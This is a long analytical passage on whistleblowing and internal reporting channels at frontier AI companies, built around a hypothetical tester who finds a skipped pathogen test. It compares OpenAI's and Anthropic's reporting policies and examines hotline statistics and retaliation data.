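Suppose the tester holds the same amount in shares. In the earlier example, speaking up was worth $30,000 to her and cost her $22,000 once the company had halved the chance of retaliation. If she also sees a 5% chance that speaking up will cost her the shares, her expected cost rises by $35,000, to $57,000, and she stays silent, even if the company has no intention of taking them. OpenAI's promise not to cancel equity matters only if she believes it, and she has some reason to doubt it because it doesn't mention tender offers.

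Her warning could also lower the value of her shares. If news of the skipped test reduced the company's value by 10%, she would lose $70,000 even if no one retaliated against her. A ban on retaliation wouldn't help with this, but letting staff sell more of their shares earlier would.

Some people speak out anyway. The morning after he left, Ho posted that frontier AI companies were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell what they could. This went against his own financial interest, but his criticism was about the company's finances, and he disclosed no safety problem.

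### Work visas

Many AI company staff in the United States are not citizens, and some hold visas that depend on their employer. If the company fires such a worker, she may have to leave the country unless she quickly finds another sponsor, even if she has enough savings to cover the lost pay. Ganz and Koch add that leaving may make it hard for her to pursue a retaliation claim in court. They propose giving whistleblowers temporary permission to stay if there is reasonable cause to believe that what they disclosed took place.

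Ganz and Koch give no figure for how many staff are in this position and describe no case in which an AI company used a visa to punish a whistleblower, so it is hard to say how much silence visas cause. But a visa can discourage disclosure even if no manager mentions it, because workers who fear dismissal already know that losing their job would put their visa at risk.

### What confidentiality has to cover

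Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection for whistleblowers, accept that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand important technical secrets to competitors. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The results of a pathogen test may contain dangerous instructions.

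The need to protect secrets doesn't justify a non-disparagement clause, because an employee can break one without revealing anything secret. Such a clause is easiest to defend in a negotiated settlement where both sides agree to stop attacking each other. Keeping the agreement itself secret is also hard to defend on security grounds. A company might want to hide how much severance it paid, but it could still let people say they had signed.

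The confidentiality agreement is harder to narrow. A company could protect its code, training methods and test materials while letting staff reveal whether it had kept its published safety promises. The tester could then say that the pathogen test never took place, and a rival would learn almost nothing from this about building a model. But some warnings can't be given without revealing dangerous details. If she had found a simple way around the model's safeguards, describing it publicly could help attackers, so she would need to tell someone who could keep it secret. She might also misjudge which details were harmless.

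The METR commenter favoured a small exception. A company would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development at a given level of risk, and staff could anonymously attach public corrections to them. The tester could add "not done for this release" beside the promise to test for pathogen risks, though her employer might still guess who wrote it if only a few people knew about the folder.

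### Exit terms in 2026

The clearest public statements about exit terms at OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, so the evidence for 2026 is mostly indirect. OpenAI promised that year to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that his company had never tied such clauses to vested equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements but was removing them, and that anyone who had signed one was free to disclose that. Both companies made an exception for mutual non-disparagement agreements, and both kept their confidentiality terms. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise didn't change the law that had let it propose such terms. Some newer statutes, however, now void gagging clauses at AI companies.

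By 2026, OpenAI employees seem to have been free to criticise the company. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers it fired that October, had recently posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so (quoted in Zvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Employees were still bound by confidentiality rules, which OpenAI cited when it fired the three. The Wall Street Journal reported that the alleged breach involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, while OpenAI said the misconduct went further.

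## How AI companies' internal channels handle a report

If the tester who found the empty folder stays at the company, she can report it internally without breaking her confidentiality agreement. Whether the company then runs the missing pathogen test depends largely on who opens her report and what that person has to do next.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for handling internal reports. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) dates from 12 January, and that version was still on its website in July. Anthropic has a separate policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks from its models. It released the current reporting policy to staff in February 2026 and to the public on 24 March. The reporting policy's main commitments also appear in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* itself, which reached version 3.4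 in July.

OpenAI handles misconduct and "AI safety concerns" differently. Staff can report either one anonymously through its Integrity Line, a hotline that its Compliance team manages. The table shows what would happen to the tester's report on each route if her company had promised the pathogen test in writing.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
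|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Colleagues and managers in normal work, then Compliance or the Integrity Line | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who does not report to that officer |
| Who looks into it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security | Compliance and subject experts, without a formal investigation | The company investigates; the officer's duties include addressing reports |
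| By when | Acknowledgement within 2 business days, update within 30 days | No set time | "Promptly" |
| Who tells the board | The company may notify the board's Audit Committee | Compliance may escalate to the board's Safety and Security Committee | The company updates the board every quarter, and promptly if it confirms a serious breach |
| What the reporter hears | The outcome, within the limits of privacy and law | That the review has ended, and the outcome where appropriate | No promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy |

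### Which problems the channel covers

At OpenAI, the skipped test could be reported as either misconduct or a safety concern. Misconduct includes intentional violations of company policies on the safe development and testing of AI. Safety concerns include gaps in launch processes and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published policy on dangerous capabilities. Skipping the test is misconduct if whoever dropped it knew that the framework required it. If the team forgot, it is a safety concern, unless the omission also broke a law.

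The tester knows only that the schedule slipped and the team dropped the test. A formal investigation could establish what people knew and intended, but she is entitled to one only if OpenAI treats her report as an allegation of misconduct. The policy doesn't specify who decides how to classify a report that fits both categories.

The choice matters because misconduct investigators try to determine whether someone broke a law or a policy, while people reviewing a safety concern try to determine whether the right decision makers had enough information. Evidence that a decision maker knew about a problem therefore strengthens a misconduct case but weakens a safety concern. Suppose a senior executive knew that the pathogen test was missing, discussed it with the safety team and released the model anyway. An investigator could find an intentional violation, while a safety reviewer could find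 that the right people had made an informed decision and close the case.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for treating most safety concerns less formally. People in the company often disagree in good faith about whether a model is ready, and resolving the disagreement takes detailed knowledge of the model. If every objection at a launch meeting set off an investigation, colleagues would have to treat one another as suspects. The safety process is therefore well suited to internal dissent, but less suited to a report that the company broke a public promise, because the company then needs to find out what happened.

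Anthropic's policy is narrower. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the company leaves other wrongdoing to internal policies that it had not made public. The tester can use this channel only if Anthropic promised her test in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to publishing regular risk reports with evaluation results for the models they cover, but the rules for those reports don't list particular tests. An executive could therefore argue that leaving out the pathogen test broke no promise, however dangerous the model turned out to be.

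A channel for reporting breaches of a company's own policy also covers less when the company relaxes that policy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, urged Anthropic to restore the commitments to pause development that it had weakened in version 3.0 of its policy. Staff can still object if the company doesn't pause, but they may no longer have a breach to report.

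In a similar but smaller case, Anthropic disclosed in an October 2024 review of its own compliance that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full capabilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the late round by clarifying the rule and lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six, so that staff wouldn't rush them. This may well have led to better tests, but a company that can rewrite its safety policy can also make a recurring breach permissible without changing what it does.

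The February 2026 update gave Anthropic staff a way to ask informally about a possible breach. This should help a tester who isn't sure whether the policy required the test, and such doubts seem to be common at AI companies. But an informal conversation doesn't count as a report, so the promises to investigate, keep a record and inform the board don't apply to it. If someone tells her skipping the test was fine and she drops the matter, the board may never hear of it.

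### Who opens the report

Anthropic's default recipient of reports is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was co-founder Jared Kaplan. The same officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models and makes judgment calls about what the policy means. This arrangement works well if the officer approved the release believing that the team had run the pathogen test, because the officer will want to know and can order the test. But if the officer knew that the test was missing, the tester is asking the officer to find fault with his own decision under his own reading of the rules.

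She probably can't tell which is true. She can instead report to an executive outside the officer's reporting line, and if her report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. According to AIWI, under the version Anthropic published in December 2025, such reports went to the company's president. The president, Daniela Amodei, is also a director and the chief executive's sister. The current wording doesn't require the director to be independent of management, so sending the reports to Amodei would still satisfy it.

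At OpenAI, Compliance coordinates the handling of reports. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls this an improvement on the company's 2024 policy, which AIWI had criticised for giving the Legal team too much control. Company lawyers have a duty to protect the company, whose interests can differ from those of someone who reports a problem. Their involvement can also make it harder to find out later what happened. If the tester sued for retaliation, OpenAI might claim that discussions of her report were covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of court. AIWI pointed out that the policy gives no assurance that the company won't do this.

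The company may need lawyers to tell it whether it has broken the law, but it could ask for that advice separately and have someone else establish the facts. AIWI also found it unclear how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. If the head of Compliance's bonus depends on the executive who ordered the release, Compliance has a reason to accept that executive's explanation.

An independent reviewer, such as a compliance officer who has never worked on biology, may be unable to judge whether the missing test mattered, which is why OpenAI brings in subject experts. But a company may employ only a few people who understand pathogen tests, and some of them may belong to the team that dropped this one. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report, but its policy mentions no such check on the experts who review safety concerns. AIWI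 couldn't tell whether those experts would come from inside or outside the company. An outside biologist bound by a confidentiality agreement would probably be the best choice for a case like this, because she would understand the science and would have had no part in the decision.

### When a request for outside advice is misconduct

The tester might want advice before she reports anything. If she sends an outside evaluator a screenshot of the empty folder and asks whether the gap is serious, she may commit misconduct under the policy meant to protect her. OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. It also lists media leaks, using unapproved communication channels, and taking documents outside its systems, unless the law allows staff to take them.

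Under OpenAI's policy, staff can report to an "outside authority" without telling the company first, and the company promises not to retaliate against good-faith reports. The policy defines outside authorities as government bodies, such as regulators, law enforcement and Congress, so a nonprofit evaluator doesn't qualify, even if it understands the safety issue better than they do. In the announcement that accompanied the policy, OpenAI (2026) accepted that staff have a right to make protected disclosures, but said it still bans them from revealing trade secrets because the technology is important to US national security.

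This part of the policy has consequences. KJZZ reported that OpenAI gave mishandling of sensitive information as its reason for the disputed firings of October 2026. The policy also lists security investigators among those who can receive and investigate misconduct reports. OpenAI's security team has reportedly used a version of ChatGPT to look for leakers, so a tester who had already talked to someone outside the company might hesitate to use a channel that could involve that team.

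A company does need some rule of this kind, but it could make consultation safer by naming a few outside experts whom staff may approach in confidence. AIWI's Third Opinion service tries to do something similar without the companies' involvement. Insiders can put anonymous questions to independent experts without revealing confidential information. The service suits a general question, such as how much a missing pathogen test matters, but it's less useful when the answer depends on confidential details of the model.

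### Anonymity when few people know

Anthropic and OpenAI both accept anonymous reports. Anthropic uses NAVEX, a reporting platform run by an outside firm. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify anonymous users of its Integrity Line, and that it can exchange messages with them there. Without an anonymous option, a company would hear mainly from people who felt safe giving their names, and it would learn least about the teams where staff are most afraid.

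Software can hide who sent a report, but the content may still identify the sender. Suppose six people knew about the empty folder. A manager with no other information would have a one-in-six chance of guessing who reported it. But the tester recently asked a colleague why the folder was empty. If that makes the manager think she is ten times as likely as each of the other five to have reported it, he will put the probability that it was her at 10/(10 + 5), or about 67%.

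The details that would make her report useful are largely the ones that would identify her. She could write only that "some required tests may be missing", which dozens of people could have written. But OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague, and a busy reviewer is unlikely to search every folder because of one sentence.

OpenAI adds to the problem by encouraging staff to raise safety concerns first in normal discussion, which is usually the quickest way to fix something. But if the tester tells her manager about the missing test and then uses the Integrity Line because nothing was done, the manager will probably guess who wrote the report.

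Investigators could protect her better by checking the test records for every model released that year. They would find the empty folder without revealing which model had prompted the search. Anthropic's promise to give its final, unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees may also help. If a report lacked a pathogen result it should have contained, any of those employees could have noticed, so a complaint about the gap would be much harder to trace.

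In the EU appendix to its policy, OpenAI promises staff that it will not reveal a reporter's identity, or information that could reveal it, to anyone but authorised personnel without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. Staff outside the EU have a weaker written guarantee. OpenAI promises them that it will share information only with a small group who need to know, which leaves more to the company's judgment.

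If the manager correctly guesses who made the report, the employee has to rely on the ban on retaliation. OpenAI's definition of retaliation is fairly broad and includes isolating someone or singling her out for negative treatment. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Managers need this exception to be able to criticise poor work, but a manager who wanted to punish the employee could also use it by giving her a bad review and insisting it was honest.

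### Deadlines and appeals

Without a deadline, someone who reports a concern can't tell a slow review from an abandoned one. After six weeks without news, the tester may conclude that nobody is going to act, even if Compliance is questioning the launch team. She might then go to a journalist unnecessarily or tell her colleagues that reporting is pointless.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and promises an update within 30 days, except in extenuating circumstances. It sets no such timeline for safety concerns, which may be more urgent. If the tester had found the empty folder a week before the release, a reply after 30 days would have come too late to delay the model. Anthropic promises to investigate "promptly," which could mean a faster or slower response, and she would have no date to hold the company to.

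Companies could set a deadline for a first decision on whether to pause a release while they continue to review a report. They can fairly object to a fixed deadline for the full answer on the grounds that technical questions take different amounts of time and that a deadline would encourage superficial answers.

OpenAI may also contact a reporter 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to ask whether she has suffered retaliation. It says it may do this in cases of retaliation, discrimination, harassment or hostile workplace, so it might not contact the tester. Even if it did, it could ask too early. If the investigation closed on day 30, OpenAI would contact her between day 60 and day 75, but a manager who wanted to retaliate might wait for her annual review.

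An appeal is useful because the first reviewer can be wrong. AIWI found no appeal process in OpenAI's policy, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't mention one. In the invented figures used earlier, a listener judged a real problem serious 60% of the time, and about 12% of real problems reached someone who could fix them. Suppose everyone whose report was dismissed at this stage appealed to a second, equally accurate reviewer whose mistakes were independent of the first's. Both would dismiss a real problem 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so at least one would take it seriously 84% of the time. The overall success rate would rise from about 12% to about 17%.

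The real gain would probably be smaller. Many people would be too discouraged or frightened to appeal, and a second reviewer who worked for the same executive might well make the same mistake. Some appeals would come from people who were wrong, and these would take reviewers' time away from new reports. An appeal is most worthwhile when it goes to someone outside the management chain, usually someone on or close to the board.

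### How a report reaches the board

A board can overrule the chief executive only on decisions it knows about. At OpenAI, the people handling a report decide whether the directors hear about it. The company may notify the Audit Committee about serious misconduct and may take a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee, but the policy gives staff no direct route to either. If the chief executive had personally decided to skip the pathogen test, the tester would have to rely on one of the chief executive's subordinates to tell the board.

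Compliance could also take her concern to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which advises on whether models are safe to release. But OpenAI's leadership can override the group, and the Future of Life Institute wants the company to remove that power. The institute found a related problem at Google DeepMind, where it is unclear which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

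Anthropic's rule is stronger because the company promises to update its board every quarter on reports of possible noncompliance, substantiated or not. If the Responsible Scaling Officer dismissed the tester's report, the directors should still learn that someone had made it. They could then ask why the folder was empty. However, Anthropic doesn't specify how much detail the directors get, and just the number of reports would be of little use.

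The board might also not hear about the skipped test for three months if the tester reported it the day after a quarterly update. Anthropic promises to notify the board promptly of a report that involves a material safety risk, but only after it has substantiated the report. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. The company regularly briefs the Trust on its risk reports, but its commitment to give updates about noncompliance mentions only the board.

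If every concern went straight to the directors, they would need someone to sort the reports, because most of them have other jobs and can't assess dozens of technical disputes. That person might work for management. The directors would have much less to read if they received a regular list of all reports, with a direct route only for those about top executives.

Anthropic has another check that doesn't depend on anyone speaking up. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the pathogen test were one of those procedures, the reviewer might find the empty folder without the tester's help, though by then the public could have been using the model for months.

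### What AIWI found in OpenAI's policy

AIWI has published the most detailed outside assessment of either policy. It reviewed OpenAI's three-page 2024 policy with specialists in whistleblowing and employment law and sent the company 13 recommendations. It then compared the recommendations with the 13-page policy that followed, and judged that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer.

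That score combines full and partial changes. AIWI said that two of the three critical improvements, a stronger Compliance team and a separate category for safety concerns, only partly resolved its criticism. OpenAI also said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so the score isn't a measure of AIWI's influence. The assessment was preliminary and covered only OpenAI's written policy. OpenAI may have good practices that the policy doesn't mention, or may not follow the policy.

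Of the remaining gaps, the most important is probably whether staff can enforce the company's promises. Most US technology companies can dismiss an employee without giving a reason, and their contracts often make clear that internal policies don't limit this power. The tester might therefore find that OpenAI's ban on retaliation gives her no grounds to sue beyond those the law already provides. AIWI wanted the policy to state whether its promises were legally binding.

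AIWI also compared OpenAI's policy with the channel that California's AI law requires. It concluded that OpenAI met the core requirements but had not written down some specific ones, including monthly updates to the person who made the report and a separate process for misconduct by senior leaders.

AIWI advises AI company staff to consult an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious internally. To support this advice, it cites SEC figures showing that about 75% of people whose tips succeeded had first reported internally, as had 95% of people in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. If both figures described the same population, people who first reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the SEC, since (95/75) ÷ (5/25) ≈ 6.3.

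The figures describe different groups, so the true ratio could be much higher or lower. Some difference is almost inevitable, because a company can't easily retaliate without knowing who reported it. The advice to see a lawyer first seems sensible anyway, since it costs the tester little if she can get free help. The figures are a weaker reason to avoid internal channels altogether, because a colleague may be able to run the missing test this week, while a regulator might take months to understand why it mattered.

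### What the other companies disclose

OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its reporting policy when it released its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025, AIWI and more than 35 other signatories began a campaign for the rest of the industry to do the same. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the same month, urged Anthropic to match OpenAI's openness, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy in December. When AIWI published its assessment in January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still had not released theirs.

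*AI Companies*, the open call from AIWI's campaign, argues that publishing a policy would do a company almost no harm, because a description of who reads reports contains no trade secrets. Publication also lets employees find out how the channel works without asking anyone. One insider wrote in AIWI's survey that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically told which of their staff had taken training on whistleblowing. If so, employees there could attract attention just by trying to understand the process.

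The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on "governance and accountability". Three of the category's four indicators concern whistleblowing: how open the company is about its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns.

| Company | Governance and accountability grade |
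|---|---|
| Anthropic | B |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− |
| Meta | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The fourth indicator covers company structure, so the grades don't measure reporting channels alone. The Future of Life Institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, four months before OpenAI fired the three safety researchers.

Only four of the nine companies' policies scored any points on the index for protections specific to AI safety, such as protecting someone who reports a breach of the company's own safety framework. Only two scored points for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators.

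The index rated the quality of Meta's policy reasonably well but criticised how the company treats dissent in practice. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, Meta used a non-disparagement agreement to obtain an emergency arbitration ruling that stops her from promoting the book. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta employees who know about her case may not be reassured by the written policy.

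Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's survey, which included 16 questions about whistleblowing. xAI didn't, so the graders had to rely on public material. According to AIWI, an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands placed Google, DeepMind's parent company, in the bottom three. Microsoft appears in neither the index nor AIWI's ratings.

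The index's record of past incidents is a poor guide to how a company would treat a safety report. Many of the incidents have little to do with AI safety. In one, a Google sales employee complained about her manager's sexual remarks to clients, and a London tribunal later dismissed all her claims. The index found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean that those companies treat critics well or that nobody there dares to speak publicly.

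Surveying staff would be more informative. The index's standard of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of employees agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company could run one in a week, and publishing the results every year would let outsiders see whether trust was rising or falling.

### How often staff use the channels

No frontier developer regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. AIWI counts publishing this data as its second level of transparency, after publishing the policy, and none of the six companies it rated had reached that level. Anthropic has come closest. According to AIWI, the company informally shared some information about use of its channel during a review with METR, and its December 2025 policy made it the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring how well its reporting system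 works.

Companies in other industries disclose more. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics about whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports.

The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret. If an AI company received three reports in a year, its staff might have seen few problems, solved most problems in ordinary meetings, or been too afraid to report. It would help to know how many reports were anonymous, how many led to a change, and how many of the people who made them had left the company a year later. At a small company, some of these figures could identify individuals, so the company might have to combine several years of data.

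Anthropic must already track noncompliance reports to brief its board every quarter. Publishing a yearly total and the share it substantiated would take very little extra work.

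## What data from corporate hotlines shows

If OpenAI or Anthropic published how many reports its staff filed each year, outsiders would need some idea of what a high or low number meant. The best evidence comes from ordinary companies, whose hotlines have received millions of reports of problems such as bullying, theft and falsified accounts.

### Heavier use and fewer lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US firms. US law requires listed companies to have a channel for complaints about accounting (Audit Analytics, *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*, 2019), so the researchers looked at how actively firms used theirs. They counted the reports, measured how much information each contained, and checked how often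 managers reviewed them. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits (those large enough to matter to investors).

The percentages usually quoted for this result come from 2018 drafts, which covered fewer firms than the published study. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* compares firms whose use of their reporting systems differed by one standard deviation. If use follows a bell curve, that is the gap between an average firm and one that uses its system more than 84% of firms do. Firms with heavier use had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. In another draft, quoted in Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, the one-year figures were 3.8% and 9.1%. The figures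 changed little between drafts, but they are still only a rough guide to the size of the published effect.

Something other than the reports may have prevented the lawsuits. Firms that used their systems heavily also tended to be older, more profitable and better governed, and a well-run company may avoid lawsuits for many other reasons. Suppose well-run firms average 20 reports and two lawsuits a year, while badly run firms average five reports and four lawsuits. Firms with more reports would then have fewer lawsuits even if nobody read the reports. Researchers can adjust for profits and governance scores, but probably not for everything that makes a company well run.

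Firms with more hotline reports had fewer lawsuits. Stubben and Welch reasonably argue that these firms should have had more lawsuits if the number of reports mainly reflected how much was going wrong. A large number of reports is therefore probably not a sign of an unusually troubled company.

The data came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and software for managing reports and also runs Anthropic's anonymous channel. NAVEX benefits if companies believe that more reports are good for them. The finding may still be right, but other researchers can't easily check it because the data is proprietary. NAVEX also withheld the text of the reports.

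Lawsuits are also an incomplete measure of safety. If the tester's company releases its model without the pathogen test and nothing bad happens, probably nobody will sue, so the skipped test would not appear as a failure in a study of this kind. Stubben and Welch (2018) also found that fast-growing firms used their reporting systems less, which is a little worrying for an industry growing as quickly as AI.

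Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, found that second-hand reports were more useful than first-hand ones for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Their explanation is that first-hand complaints are more often minor ("My thermostat is broken"), while second-hand reports more often accuse a colleague of something serious. Reports with few details were also particularly useful. Compliance officers told the researchers that some employees write very little at first to see who responds, then explain the rest in conversation.

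The tester saw the empty folder herself, but a colleague told her that the team had dropped the test. A reviewer who discounted second-hand information might discount the most important part of her report. If she wrote only two vague sentences, the reviewer would do better to write back than to close the case.

### What a low number can mean

Many leadership teams told their compliance officers that the "goal" was zero reports, according to Stubben and Welch. A company can reach zero by having no problems, but it is much easier to leave staff unaware of the hotline or afraid to use it. Welch and Stubben mention managers who changed the hotline's phone number.

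The number of reports is roughly the number of people who see a problem multiplied by the share of them who report it. Four reports could mean that five people saw a problem or that 100 did. To tell which, a company needs a separate estimate of how many people saw a problem, and an anonymous survey is the obvious way to get one.

The measured reporting rate depends on how the survey question is worded. *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (Ethics Resource Center, 2012) found that 65% of US employees who said in 2011 that they had seen misconduct also said they had reported it. When researchers instead asked about a list of specific kinds of misconduct, the rate was 52%. Some people had evidently seen things on the list without thinking of them as misconduct. An AI company could ask whether staff had seen "a required safety test left unfinished at release", since some of them might not call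 this a safety problem.

Hotline figures also miss most internal reports. In the same survey, 56% of first reports went to the employee's supervisor and only 5% to a hotline. A company that logs only hotline calls and web forms may therefore record few reports even when employees often raise concerns with their managers.

The most detailed current benchmarks are in NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. NAVEX sells hotlines and customised versions of these benchmarks, so it has an interest in persuading companies that the figures matter.

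| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median reports per 100 employees | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| Median share of reports substantiated | 46% | 44% |
| Median time to close a case | 21 days | 28 days |
| Share of retaliation reports substantiated | 18% | 16% |
| Median time to close a retaliation case | 32 days | 35 days |

At the median rate, a company with 1,000 employees would receive 16 or 17 reports a year. But a tenth of organisations received about 0.3 reports per 100 employees or fewer, and another tenth received at least 13.6. Some of the variation comes from record-keeping. The median was 2.36 for organisations that logged reports from every source and 1.06 for those that logged only hotline and web reports. Nearly half of all reports concerned workplace conduct, such as incivility and harassment, so an AI company could match the median without receiving any report about its models.

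NAVEX also leaves out organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year. A company with 500 employees needs two reports per 100 employees to be included, which is above the median. The quietest companies are therefore missing from the figures, and these are the companies where it is most important to know whether staff have few problems to report or are not reporting them.

Other measures help to interpret a low count, though each can mislead on its own. A large share of anonymous reports may mean that staff are afraid. Safecall (2026), another hotline vendor, says 56% of its cases are anonymous, compared with 28.5% of reporters in Welch and Stubben's older US data. The two vendors have different customers, so there is no obvious normal level. If the anonymous share rises while the total falls, named reporters have probably stopped coming forward. If both rise, frightened people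 may have started to report, which is an improvement.

The share of reports that investigators substantiate is also easy to misread. If a company received only three reports and confirmed all three, its staff may believe they need solid proof before saying anything, and may be keeping reasonable suspicions to themselves. A very low share could mean that staff often misjudge what they see, or that investigators dismiss reports too easily.

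Slow cases discourage people from reporting again, and the median case took a week longer to close in 2025 than in 2024. NAVEX suggests that investigators had more reports to handle and that AI tools may have added steps, because a person has to check the automated analysis. A company can close cases quickly by barely investigating them, so the time to close means little unless someone occasionally re-examines a sample of closed cases.

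Complaints of retaliation are the hardest to interpret. Companies substantiated only 16% of them, compared with a median of 44% for all reports. Retaliation is hard to prove, and some complaints will be mistaken, but the company is also judging its own managers. It would learn more by checking whether, a year after filing reports, employees had received worse reviews or smaller raises than similar colleagues, or had been dismissed more often. That check would also catch retaliation that nobody had complained about.

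ECI's *Increasing Employee Reporting Free From Retaliation* (2015) suggests that companies can do a lot to reduce retaliation. Only 4% of people who reported misconduct at companies with the most effective ethics programmes said they suffered retaliation, compared with 53% at companies without effective programmes. The true effect is probably smaller. If employees' own answers determined which programmes counted as effective, people who had suffered retaliation would probably not have rated their company's programme highly.

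### The dispute over reporting inside first

The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially when a company's legal department handles the reports. AIWI passes this warning on to AI company staff, along with a finding that more than nine in ten retaliation cases against corporate whistleblowers involve people who had reported internally.

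*Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues, covers decisions published between 2010 and 2018 under the two main US laws that protect whistleblowers in finance and at listed companies. In the 102 cases where the record made clear where the employee had reported, 91% had reported only internally, 5% only to the government, and 4% to both. Of the 19 employees ruled to have suffered illegal retaliation, 18 (95%) had reported only internally.

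Kohn and colleagues conclude that people who report internally face higher rates of retaliation. But calculating a rate requires counting everyone who reported, and those who suffered no retaliation don't appear in court cases.

Suppose 1,000 people report problems, 950 internally and 50 to the government, and 20% of each group suffer retaliation. The victims are then 190 people who reported internally and 10 who reported to the government. Internal reporters make up 95% of the victims, even though the risk is the same for both groups.

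To compare the risks, let s be the share of victims who reported internally and b the share of all reporters who did so. The risk of reporting internally, relative to the risk of reporting externally, is

[s/(1 − s)] ÷ [b/(1 − b)]

If s is 95%, the answer depends almost entirely on b, the share of all reporters who use internal channels. If b is 75%, internal reporters face about six times the risk that other reporters do. If b is 95%, the two groups face equal risk, and if b is 99%, internal reporters face about a fifth of the risk that others do.

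In the Ethics Resource Center's 2011 survey, 18% of employees who reported misconduct went outside the company at some point, but only 2% never told their employer.

| Where the person reported | Share of people who reported (2011 survey) | Share of the 102 retaliation cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only inside | 82% | 91% |
| Inside and outside | 16% | 4% |
| Only outside | 2% | 5% |

Whether internal or external reporters seem more likely to end up in a retaliation case depends on who counts as external. Purely internal reporters are 82% of reporters and 91% of the cases. People who went only outside are 2% of reporters but 5% of the cases, so they seem more than twice as likely as purely internal reporters to end up in one: (5/2) ÷ (91/82) ≈ 2.3. But if everyone who ever went outside counts as external, that group is 18% of reporters and only 9% of the cases, and purely internal reporters seem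 more than twice as likely to end up in one: (91/82) ÷ (9/18) ≈ 2.2.

Neither ratio is very reliable. The survey covered every kind of misconduct and counted reports to anyone outside the company, while the court cases concerned securities and similar laws. The 5% represents about five people. Published decisions also leave out people who settled, never sued or never learned why they lost their jobs.

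External reporting can still be safer when it hides who reported, and some US laws let whistleblowers go to the government anonymously. But an anonymous internal channel can offer the same protection. Anonymity also protects someone like the tester less, because their manager may guess who contacted the government.

Stephen Kohn is a whistleblower lawyer and chairs the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for stronger legal protection for internal reporters. The 91% figure is relevant to that campaign because a 2018 Supreme Court ruling limited one of the two laws to people who report to the SEC. If most people who need protection reported only internally, that law doesn't protect most of them, whether or not internal reporting is riskier. But Kohn also wants whistleblowers to use the data when deciding whom to tell, according to *Internal Whistleblowers Make up Over 90% of Corporate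 Retaliation Cases* (Schweller, 2024). The figure can't support that advice without a base rate. Schweller, who reported on the study for Whistleblower Network News, also co-authored its published summary and worked for Kohn's law firm.

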